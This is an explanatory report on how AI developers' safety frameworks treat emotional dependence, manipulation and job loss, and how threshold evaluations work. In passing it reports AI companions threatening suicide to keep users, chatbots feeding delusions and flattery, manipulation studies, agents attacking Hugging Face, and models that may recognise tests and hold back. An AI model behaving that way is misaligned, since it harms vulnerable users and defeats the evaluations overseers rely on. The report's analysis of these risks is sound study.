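Emotional dependence, like loss of control, can happen without a malicious user, and it doesn't require a very capable model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set no threshold for it in their frameworks, so none of them has committed in those frameworks to pause training, internal use or release because of it.

OpenAI has a product test for emotional dependence instead of a capability threshold. On October 27, 2025, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add "emotional reliance", its term for the problem, to its standard safety tests for future models. The test is separate from the Preparedness Framework, and the announcement gives no score at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

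### What counts as dependence

OpenAI looks for signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" that damages a user's wellbeing or ties to other people, or leads them to neglect their duties. This definition requires harm to the user, so an accountant who asks ChatGPT about spreadsheets all day uses it heavily but isn't emotionally dependent on it. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a clearer case, a woman in her twenties who used the companion service Character.AI intensely for 15 or 16 months, sometimes for six to eight hours a day. Better evidence of dependence than the hours is that she hid the habit from her boyfriend and that it contributed to the end of their relationship.

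Attachment can be harmless or even useful. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies AI companions, thinks it can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. Psychologists also dispute whether these bonds are attachment in the technical sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but found that the studies did not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

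Emotional dependence differs from persuasion, which changes what a person believes or does and may take only one conversation. A user can become dependent without changing their opinions. Dependence is a condition of the user, so it also differs from sycophancy, AI researchers' term for a model's habit of flattery. Flattery can encourage dependence, but people can also come to depend on a blunt companion. OpenAI listed reductions in sycophancy and dependence as separate improvements when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Earlier, in April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, although no capability threshold required it to.

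Delusions are a separate harm from emotional dependence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how the chatbot encouraged Brooks for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. The harm came from false beliefs, which OpenAI tracks under psychosis and mania. One person can be both delusional and emotionally dependent, so OpenAI's counts of affected users overlap.

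### What OpenAI's test measures

OpenAI uses language models to grade a model's replies in more than 1,000 conversations, which it selected because they were likely to produce bad answers. A reply passes if it doesn't break the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI reported that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%, so the failure rate fell by about 95%.

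Other measures improved less. OpenAI estimated that bad replies in real conversations fell by about 80%. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. These comparisons use different baseline models and conversations, so the numbers shouldn't match exactly, but the largest gain came from the measure OpenAI controlled most. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the company's mental health tests. The automated grader's score of 97.6% mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's written guidance. It also leaves little room to detect further progress, although OpenAI meant the test to stay difficult.

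OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The model thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, and asks what makes talking to it easier. The reply is sensible, but the user may return every night. Because OpenAI grades individual replies, a model could pass every time even if many users depend on it.

### Persuasion and manipulation as thresholds

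From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* covered a related danger, persuasion. It set four levels by comparing what a model could write or say with increasingly strong human persuasion.

| Level | How persuasive the model could be | If the risk stayed at this level after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | OpenAI could release the model |
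| Medium | As persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person | OpenAI could release the model |
| High | As persuasive as someone who can change a whole country's views | OpenAI could develop the model further but not release it |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | OpenAI could continue only work that made the model safer |

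One sample test would check whether a digital "friend" changed people's political beliefs more over a long series of conversations when it was a model than when it was a human. OpenAI had therefore considered that a relationship might make a model more persuasive, but the test measured only changes in political beliefs. It would have recorded no effect on a lonely participant who talked to the friend every night and kept the same politics. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion, which allowed the company to release it.

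OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's categories in April 2025 because it judged that the risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for labelling AI-generated content. It promised to keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional wellbeing. Although labels may help a voter who doubts a video, they do little for someone who loves an AI companion and already knows it is artificial.

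Critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and noted that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended restoring the category, though a model's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence. The more serious objection is that OpenAI seems to have assumed that the harm from persuasion would stay ordinary and reversible, while the old Critical level described far stronger persuasion. A model that could make almost anyone act against their own interest could also influence the people who would have to switch it off.

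In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework, which it still calls exploratory. In the current version, a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft as for its biological and cyber levels. It considers anything more burdensome unjustified because the harm would develop more slowly and society could build defences. The level belongs to the framework's misuse section, so it covers cases where somebody uses the model to manipulate people, but users can become emotionally dependent on a model without anyone using it that way.

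*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether its models can manipulate people. In nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a group. Some participants got material that involved no AI. Others talked to a model that either had been told to use manipulative tactics or steered the conversation without that instruction. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and observed what people did, for example in a simulated investment.

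Random assignment makes this good evidence that the models caused the changes, at least in the laboratory. The models were least effective on health topics, and success on one topic did not predict success on another, so a single score for manipulative ability would be misleading. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than the non-AI material did, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models. It stayed below the alert threshold.

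Harmful manipulation is also one of four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers don't have to follow the Code if they can show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. EPD (2025), a European group that promotes democracy, called the Code's treatment of manipulation too vague to capture the risks to elections. In its legal framework, OpenAI associates harmful manipulation with influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a test for harmful manipulation.

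Emotional dependence would fit better under another part of the Code, which expects developers to look for further systemic risks, including risks to public health, because a companion app that makes one user lonelier does not much resemble a coordinated campaign. But a developer would first have to decide that dependence was a systemic risk.

### What the studies can show about cause

The largest early experiment came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, each randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the advantage faded among people who used the chatbot heavily. In general, heavier users were lonelier and more dependent.

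The random assignment supports conclusions about the effects of voice and topic. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of heavy use, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because every participant had one.

OpenAI published an analysis of ordinary use alongside the trial. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, and researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional use was rare overall and concentrated in a small group. The analysis helps researchers decide whom to study, but they can't use it to separate the chatbot's effect from problems users already had.

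In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would have been around 1.2 million people. The estimate may include people who are attached without being dependent, because OpenAI can see when someone tells ChatGPT they love it but usually can't see whether that person has stopped meeting friends.

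Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million are attached, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

correct flags: 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

false flags: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

Only about 12% of the flagged users would be attached, and the apparent rate would be more than seven times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

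Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, 404 Media reported in November 2026. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. A single survey can't show whether using AI this way made them lonelier or whether they turned to it because they were already lonely.

About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used an AI companion. Even if the 7% without such a friendship all used AI companions, 26% of respondents, or nearly four fifths of companion users, would have both. Most of these young people are evidently adding AI to their friendships instead of replacing them, although the survey doesn't show how those friendships are faring.

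Two smaller studies from 2026, both preprints described by IBTimes UK, looked at people who were already deeply involved. University of Washington researchers studied 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some companions generated pleas for affection, and one generated a suicide threat after the user suggested breaking up. A team led by Carnegie Mellon University analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people who had struggled to leave their companions. The studies can help identify how a product might retain users, but they can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers looked for people who had it.

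### Why a capability threshold fits badly

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o, yet users found it colder and OpenAI found it was better at avoiding unhealthy reliance. Under a capability threshold, the safer model would have counted as the more dangerous one. OpenAI then cut bad replies by a further 80%, by its own estimate, in the seven weeks between two versions of GPT-5. If retraining a model's manner can change the danger this much, a company could also increase the danger by accident, without making the model more capable.

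Much of the danger comes from the product around the model. The same model could run a coding tool, where few people would become emotionally attached to it, and a companion app that remembers birthdays and sends a message when the user has been away. A product team can add such features long after the model has passed its safety tests. General-purpose chatbots can also pose this danger. Jessica Szczuka, a social psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, found that ChatGPT sometimes produced twice as much self-disclosure as its users and initiated intimate exchanges.

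Dependence also takes time to develop, which is one reason it falls outside the harms that OpenAI's framework tracks. A test before release might last a few weeks, while the Character.AI user's habit lasted more than a year, longer than most models stay their developer's newest. The effect also varies from person to person. Nightly conversations might help a grieving widower but keep a shy teenager from making friends, and an average across the two would show no effect.

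### A trigger based on users

A workable trigger would probably count affected people instead of measuring a model's ability. A developer could publish the number of users per million who show both strong attachment and signs of harm, such as neglected work or abandoned friendships, for at least four weeks. Outside clinicians would check a sample of the flagged conversations. If the number rose by more than a set amount after an update, the developer would have to pause the rollout until it fixed the cause.

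To know whether the update was responsible, the company would need to leave a random group of users on the old version. The groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 1,500 to 1,800 per million would take about 290,000 people in each group. ChatGPT has more than enough users for this, but a small companion app, which may pose a greater danger to each user, does not.

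The developer would also have to choose the limit before measuring the rate, because a company that already knows its rate can pick a limit that suits it. By OpenAI's attachment estimate, ChatGPT would have exceeded a fixed limit of 1,000 per million in October 2025, but not one of 2,000.

GPT-4o is the obvious test case for this idea. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them protested. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes how De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after both the GPT-5 launch and an earlier update to the companion app Replika. The Replika update, in February 2023, removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children.

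The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums. Users wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 15% for ChatGPT and 20% for Replika also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The change was sudden, so the updates probably caused the reaction. But people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are not typical users, and the researchers classified words without diagnosing anyone. Some of the anger at GPT-5 probably came from people who preferred the old model for their work. The study is stronger evidence that people can be hurt by losing a chatbot companion than that they were hurt by having one.

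Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4o would have met a rate-based trigger. The company published its first estimate of the rate more than two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, and gave no earlier figure. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure counts everyone who chose GPT-4o, whatever their reason. The remaining users probably included many of the most attached, so the share at risk could have risen as the number of users fell.

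The case also shows that withdrawing a model is a poor emergency response to emotional dependence. Taking a model offline stops it from helping people make weapons, but taking away a companion may hurt the people the threshold was meant to protect. It would be better to close the model to new users, give existing users plenty of notice and change its manner in stages. Holding a model back before release would avoid the problem, since nobody would be attached to it yet, but there would also be no users to count. A slow rollout to a limited group is probably the best compromise.

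### China's rules on human-like AI

China addresses emotional dependence in law, which goes further than any developer's framework. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, and final rules followed in 2026. Under the draft, providers could not design services with the goal of replacing social contact or encouraging dependence. They had to assess how dependent their users were, intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

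These duties applied to products regardless of how capable the underlying model was. This approach suits emotional dependence better than a capability threshold does. The draft also required a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, so some obligations grew with the number of people at risk. It did not set a rate of dependence at which a provider had to withdraw a product.

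The two-hour reminder is easy to enforce, but it is triggered by heavy use rather than dependence, and someone who spends 90 minutes with an AI companion every night would never see it. Assessing dependence directly would be more relevant, but companies would have to analyse people's most intimate conversations, and most of the people they flagged might not be dependent, as in the example above.

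Two of the draft's other provisions address problems that users have described. One required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to leave and barred them from obstructing users who wanted to go, as a companion does when it threatens suicide. The other required providers to handle the withdrawal of a feature properly, for example by announcing it in advance.

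## Job loss

No leading developer's safety framework has a threshold for job loss, and none of these companies appears to have promised to pause training or release because of it. Their leaders often discuss it, however, and Anthropic has published a plan for dealing with it whose numerical thresholds are levels of unemployment at which governments should act.

### Who has called for slowing down

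The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated a prediction from 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The range is wide because some employers will take years to adopt AI, but Amodei wrote that slow adoption would "merely buy us time".

Anthropic came closest to naming job loss as a reason to slow down in its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June. Anthropic (2026) wrote that if disruption outpaced the economy's ability to adapt, at around 10% unemployment, it would support rules and incentives to control how quickly firms replace workers with AI, but it did not promise to hold back a model.

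*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. The essay lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but its two reasons for slowing down are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Two other leaders have suggested slowing AI development. Both may have had jobs partly in mind, but neither is reported to have given job loss as the reason. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace would be good for society, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* reports that he also criticised governments and economists there for failing to grasp the scale of the coming changes. In July, Sam Altman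 of OpenAI said developers might need to slow down voluntarily to give society a chance to catch up, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*. When Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might pace its development, the concerns reported in The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) were about safety.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI does not list job loss among the dangers it tracks or those it is still researching. Job loss least clearly meets two of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger: that tests can measure it, and that the harm is sudden or cannot be remedied.

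The danger must be plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the model's abilities to severe harm. For job loss, the path begins when employers give a model the work that junior staff used to do and hire fewer people. The people who aren't hired then struggle to find similar jobs because the same model can do those too. Amodei's example is entry-level work in finance, consulting and law, which requires similar general abilities. If a technology disrupted only one of these fields, workers could turn to the other two, but AI could disrupt all three at once. Many economists doubt that this would end in mass unemployment, but the path is credible enough to meet the plausibility criterion.

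A risk must also be measurable, with tests of ability that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Job loss currently fails this criterion because models have improved greatly on tests of professional work without a visible rise in unemployment.

Severity depends on what counts as damage. The American labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was 4.3% in June 2026. If it rose to 10%, the number of extra people out of work would be

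170 million × 5.7% ≈ 9.7 million

If about 9.7 million workers each lost $50,000 a year in pay, the total would be about $485 billion a year, which is well within OpenAI's "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". But if AI did the same work more cheaply, much of the lost pay would go to companies as profits or to customers as lower prices. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether harm to workers counts when other people gain as much.

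OpenAI requires the harm to be "net new", meaning that the tools of 2021 could not have produced it at all, or not at the same scale or cost. Mass unemployment in itself is not new, since the American rate reached almost 15% in April 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. But a lasting fall in demand for office work would probably meet this criterion, because no tool from 2021 could have done the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers all at once.

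On the usual view, job loss does not meet the last criterion, that the harm be sudden or irremediable. OpenAI has applied this criterion somewhat flexibly. It began tracking self-improvement in 2025 because the risk was "potentially irremediable", and someone who expects a permanent fall in demand for human labour could argue the same about jobs. The comparison is limited, because a government can replace lost income, but nobody has a proven way to regain control of an AI system that has escaped it.

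### Ability, adoption and unemployment

A threshold for job loss could be based on whether AI can do people's work, whether employers use it for that work, or whether people are unemployed as a result. These measures currently give very different results.

AI agents' ability to do paid work has grown fastest. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

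OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests models on work from 44 occupations. Specialists compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with an expert's, without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons, and GPT-5.2 did so in about 71% that December. In autumn 2025, AI nearly matched professionals on GDPval but failed 39 out of 40 projects on the other test. GDPval's tasks are shorter and more tightly specified, which probably explains much of the gap. A company that set a 50% threshold could get opposite answers from the two tests.

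Neither test covers a whole job. A freelance project has a brief and a delivery date, but an employee may also have to work out what a client wants, remember why a colleague rejected the same idea last year, and take the blame when something goes wrong.

AI adoption is well behind what AI can do. *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, August 2026) reported that one in five American companies used AI in at least one part of their business, rising to two in five in the information sector. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no job in which AI systematically handled every task.

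Anthropic can also see what people use Claude for. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reported that users were increasingly handing over whole tasks instead of working through them with the model. In a 2026 Anthropic study, Massenkoff and McCrory compared this use with what language models could do. In computing and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's use covered only 33%. Workers also use other companies' models, so the true gap is probably smaller.

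Unemployment has barely changed. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a rate of 4.3%, which was low by historical standards, and McCrory said it was puzzling that unemployment had not risen given how quickly AI had improved. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic increase in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of AI use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations, although their data ended in 2024, before AI agents were very useful.

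The evidence about young workers is less reassuring. Using records from a large American payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Massenkoff and McCrory also found signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but the result was only just statistically significant.

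These findings are compatible. An employer can shrink its junior staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. A graduate who doesn't get one of these jobs may stay at university, work in a shop or stop looking, none of which adds to the unemployment rate. It is harder to establish that AI is the cause, because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the economic effects of COVID-19 were easy to see because they were large and sudden, while a gradual change leaves room for other explanations.

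### What developers propose instead

Anthropic wants governments to prepare responses to job loss in advance and use the unemployment rate as the main trigger, because the rate is familiar and regularly measured. Anthropic's framework has three tiers.

| Unemployment | Situation | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Normal headline figures, but workers have to change jobs faster than they can adapt | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
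| About 10% | A recession-level shock | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Record output alongside lasting unemployment | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income or public funds that own shares in AI companies |

Anthropic recommends starting the 5% measures now. The investment accounts need years to grow, so a government that waited for mass unemployment would open them too late to help. Wage insurance would cover part of the difference in pay when someone loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one. Anthropic admits the evidence for some of these measures is mixed. For example, wage insurance has worked well in the United States but less well in Canada and Germany.

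The right response also depends on whether the shock is temporary. Paying firms to keep their staff makes sense if demand for those workers will recover. Anthropic warns that if demand never recovers, such policies could make matters worse by tying people's incomes even more closely to jobs that are disappearing. During the shock, a government can't tell from the unemployment rate which case it faces, so it could follow the tiers correctly and still choose the wrong remedy.

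The economic half of Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the reasoning behind these proposals. Governments have usually had to weigh reducing inequality against economic growth, on the assumption that growth is hard to achieve. Amodei expects powerful AI to make growth plentiful and sharing it the main problem. He therefore argues that governments should measure displacement better and pay employers and workers to slow it, even if this causes some inefficiency. If demand for labour falls permanently, he thinks they should tax AI companies or capital gains to support a large part of the workforce. He considers people's need for purpose ultimately more important than their need for income, but doesn't think policy can meet it directly. He would also let governments block the release of dangerous models, but not because of job loss.

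Anthropic commits $350 million to research and a fellowship programme in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as the essay. That could pay for useful trials, but it is only about $36 for each of the 9.7 million people in the earlier example. Outside the companies, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, signed a letter in July asking policymakers for research and guardrails, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

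### The case for economic policy over a pause

The argument that job loss does not justify pausing AI has four premises: the harm is gradual, it is reversible, it can be compensated, and no single company can prevent it.

Any harm so far has been gradual. A Carnegie Endowment map of the debate places Acemoglu and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan among those who expect it to be more than ten years before AI can do many work tasks reliably. It places Amodei and Altman among those who expect this sooner and doubt that new jobs will appear fast enough.

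The past few years are a poor guide to how quickly AI could displace workers later. Once a model can do a job reliably, every customer can get it on the same day, and companies that have put off job cuts may make them at the same time in a recession. Even gradual job losses could justify slowing AI down, because each extra month helps if workers need time to adapt. A month's delay does little to protect against a bioweapon unless someone uses the time to build defences.

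Labour markets have also recovered from earlier shocks. Amodei notes that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that their descendants moved into factories and offices as machines took over farm work. But farm machinery couldn't do factory work or accounting, whereas a sufficiently general AI could learn the new jobs as well as the old ones. Even if the labour market recovers and the next generation finds plenty of work, a 55-year-old translator whose profession disappears may never have another career.

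A training pause would be a poor remedy for job loss, because companies could keep replacing people with the models they already had. Anthropic designed its proposals for the effects of AI that existed in June 2026 or would arrive within about a year. If those models can cause serious disruption, stopping the next model would limit the damage but not prevent it. Preventing it would require developers to restrict existing products, or governments to restrict how employers use them.

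Compensation is the premise with the best numbers behind it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets users choose assumptions about AI and see what they would imply for the American economy up to 2030. In the scenario with the largest impact, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% while the economy becomes about a third larger. If total income without AI would have been 100, then

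without AI: workers 60, investors 40

with AI: workers 0.45 × 133 ≈ 60, investors 73

Workers as a group lose nothing compared with a world without AI, and investors gain 33. A government could tax part of that gain, compensate everyone who lost a job and still leave investors better off. But workers' total of 60 could include higher pay for some and none for others, and a government might not collect the tax. Anthropic warns that American taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital, so revenue could lag as income shifts towards investors. Fortune reports that the model also leaves out business cycles and the spending that unemployed people would cut.

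Compensation is harder across borders, since a call-centre worker in Manila can't vote for a tax on Californian shareholders. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, so many countries would have no system for paying people even if they had the money. Compensation also doesn't replace what people value about their work besides the pay, which is Amodei's point about purpose.

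The last premise is that no company can solve the problem alone. Anthropic argues that a firm that slows down by itself "simply cedes the market to those that do not". It also believes that only governments can support workers comprehensively through the transition. This is mostly right. A company may be able to prevent a catastrophic attack by withholding the only model capable of enabling it, but job loss results from thousands of employers' decisions, and most of those employers could buy a slightly worse model from someone else.

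But competition also weakens promises to pause for biological or cyber risks, and companies have still adopted thresholds for those. Competition is a better argument for a common rule than for no rule, and Anthropic draws the same conclusion when it asks for uniform regulation. A common rule would be politically difficult. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as ruling out a pause because China would not join one. Companies also have some influence over job loss, since they decide whether to design and market a product as a tool for employees or a replacement for them.

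The four premises are a strong argument against one company halting training because of unemployment. They are a much weaker argument for leaving the pace of adoption entirely to the market, because the claims that job loss will be gradual and reversible are forecasts that many of the people building the technology doubt.

### A trigger with a long delay

Suppose developers agreed to hold back new models if unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by one percentage point relative to other occupations. The comparison is there because an ordinary recession would raise unemployment in both groups. Suppose also that the exposed occupations have 40 million workers, about a quarter of the American total, and that employers spend six months trying out a new model before they cut staff. Unemployment in those occupations then rises by 0.2 points a month, and stays flat elsewhere. After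 t months, the rise is

0.2 × (t − 6)

Monthly survey results are noisy, so the trigger uses a three-month average, which runs a month behind:

0.2 × (t − 7) = 1, so t = 12

If the government takes another month to publish the figures, the signal arrives 13 months after the model's release. By then the actual rise is 1.4 points, or 560,000 people. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and two successors within the next five months. A developer releasing models at that pace would have released several more before the signal arrived.

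If employers moved faster, the signal would arrive sooner but after more job losses. With a two-month trial period and a rise of 0.5 points a month, it would take six months, by which time 800,000 people would have lost their jobs.

The trigger would also miss many of the young people who seem to be affected first. American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or accountant. An added measure of how many people under 25 work in exposed occupations would help, and might already have given a warning.

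A test of ability would give the earliest warning, since a developer can run it before release, but scores can rise a long way while unemployment stays flat, as they have on the Remote Labor Index. A sensible rule would require closer reporting of how employers use any model that scores highly. Anthropic already supports reporting requirements for developers and the companies that use their models. Governments could prepare income support when those reports showed employers replacing staff, and pay it out automatically when hiring fell or unemployment rose. This support can still help people 13 months after a model's release, when holding back its successor would no longer save their jobs.

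## How a developer decides whether a threshold has been crossed

The formal thresholds for biology, hacking and loss of control are written in words, so someone has to judge whether a particular model meets them. Developers can rarely test this directly. They can't let novices try to build a real weapon, or replace all their junior researchers with a model to see whether it can do their work. Instead, they measure something easier and use the result to infer whether the model has crossed the threshold.

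### From the wording to a signature

A developer starts with a threat model. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the path to harm into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin classes the ability as a hazard because it need not lead to harm; medical researchers, for example, can use it too. Capability tests measure only the hazard. How often it would lead to an attack depends on who the attackers are and what else they need, and developers often know little about either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, says the company had a limited understanding of the likely attackers in weapons development by experts, partly because it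 lacked access to restricted information.

Staff then choose proxy tests, which are safe or simplified tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. OpenAI uses two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, so the company can run them on every model its framework covers. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the real threshold. "Deep dives" are slower exercises, such as laboratory studies or questioning by experts, that help check whether the automated tests measure the right thing.

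The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full capabilities. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). The company still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may build a better scaffold after release.

The scores inform the decision but don't settle it. OpenAI's staff collect them in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a more in-depth investigation. The group also judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, can act without the group's recommendation, and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The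 board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At Anthropic, three specialist teams tested Opus 4.6 for biology, hacking and automated research, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised their findings. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided. Under Anthropic's current policy, the same two people approve each Risk Report and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must also give approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

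### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that, before testing, staff think there is a 30% chance that a new model is past a threshold. Their test wrongly clears 40% of models that are past it and correctly clears 90% of models that are below it. The new model gets a clean result. The chance that it is past the threshold and the test cleared it anyway is

0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

and the chance that it is below the threshold and the test cleared it is

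0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

so the chance that a cleared model is past the threshold is

0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.63) = 0.16

The clean result has cut the danger by only about half, from 30% to 16%. If the test missed 10% of dangerous models instead of 40%, the answer would be

0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.63) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5%. Reducing false alarms helps far less. A test that cleared every safe model but still missed 40% of the dangerous ones would leave a chance of nearly 15%.

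The result also depends on the starting estimate, which rises as models improve. If staff start with a 60% estimate that the model has crossed the threshold, a clean result on the original test lowers it only to 40%. A developer can therefore become unable to rule out a threshold even though its tests have not become less accurate.

Running more tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests, each as good as the original, would bring the 30% down to about 8%. But if the model recognises both as tests and holds back in both, the second adds almost no information. The miss rates of real tests are also unknown, because measuring them would require models already known to be past the threshold.

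### How the tests fail

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research. In one, it made a small language model train 34 times as fast, when the cut-off was an expert's fourfold improvement. It scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks based partly on the company's past projects. Anthropic would have felt confident in ruling the threshold out if the score had been below 0.60. The company expected to stop using most of these tests. It had the same problem with its hacking tests, where the model solved about 100% of one set of challenges when it had 30 attempts at each.

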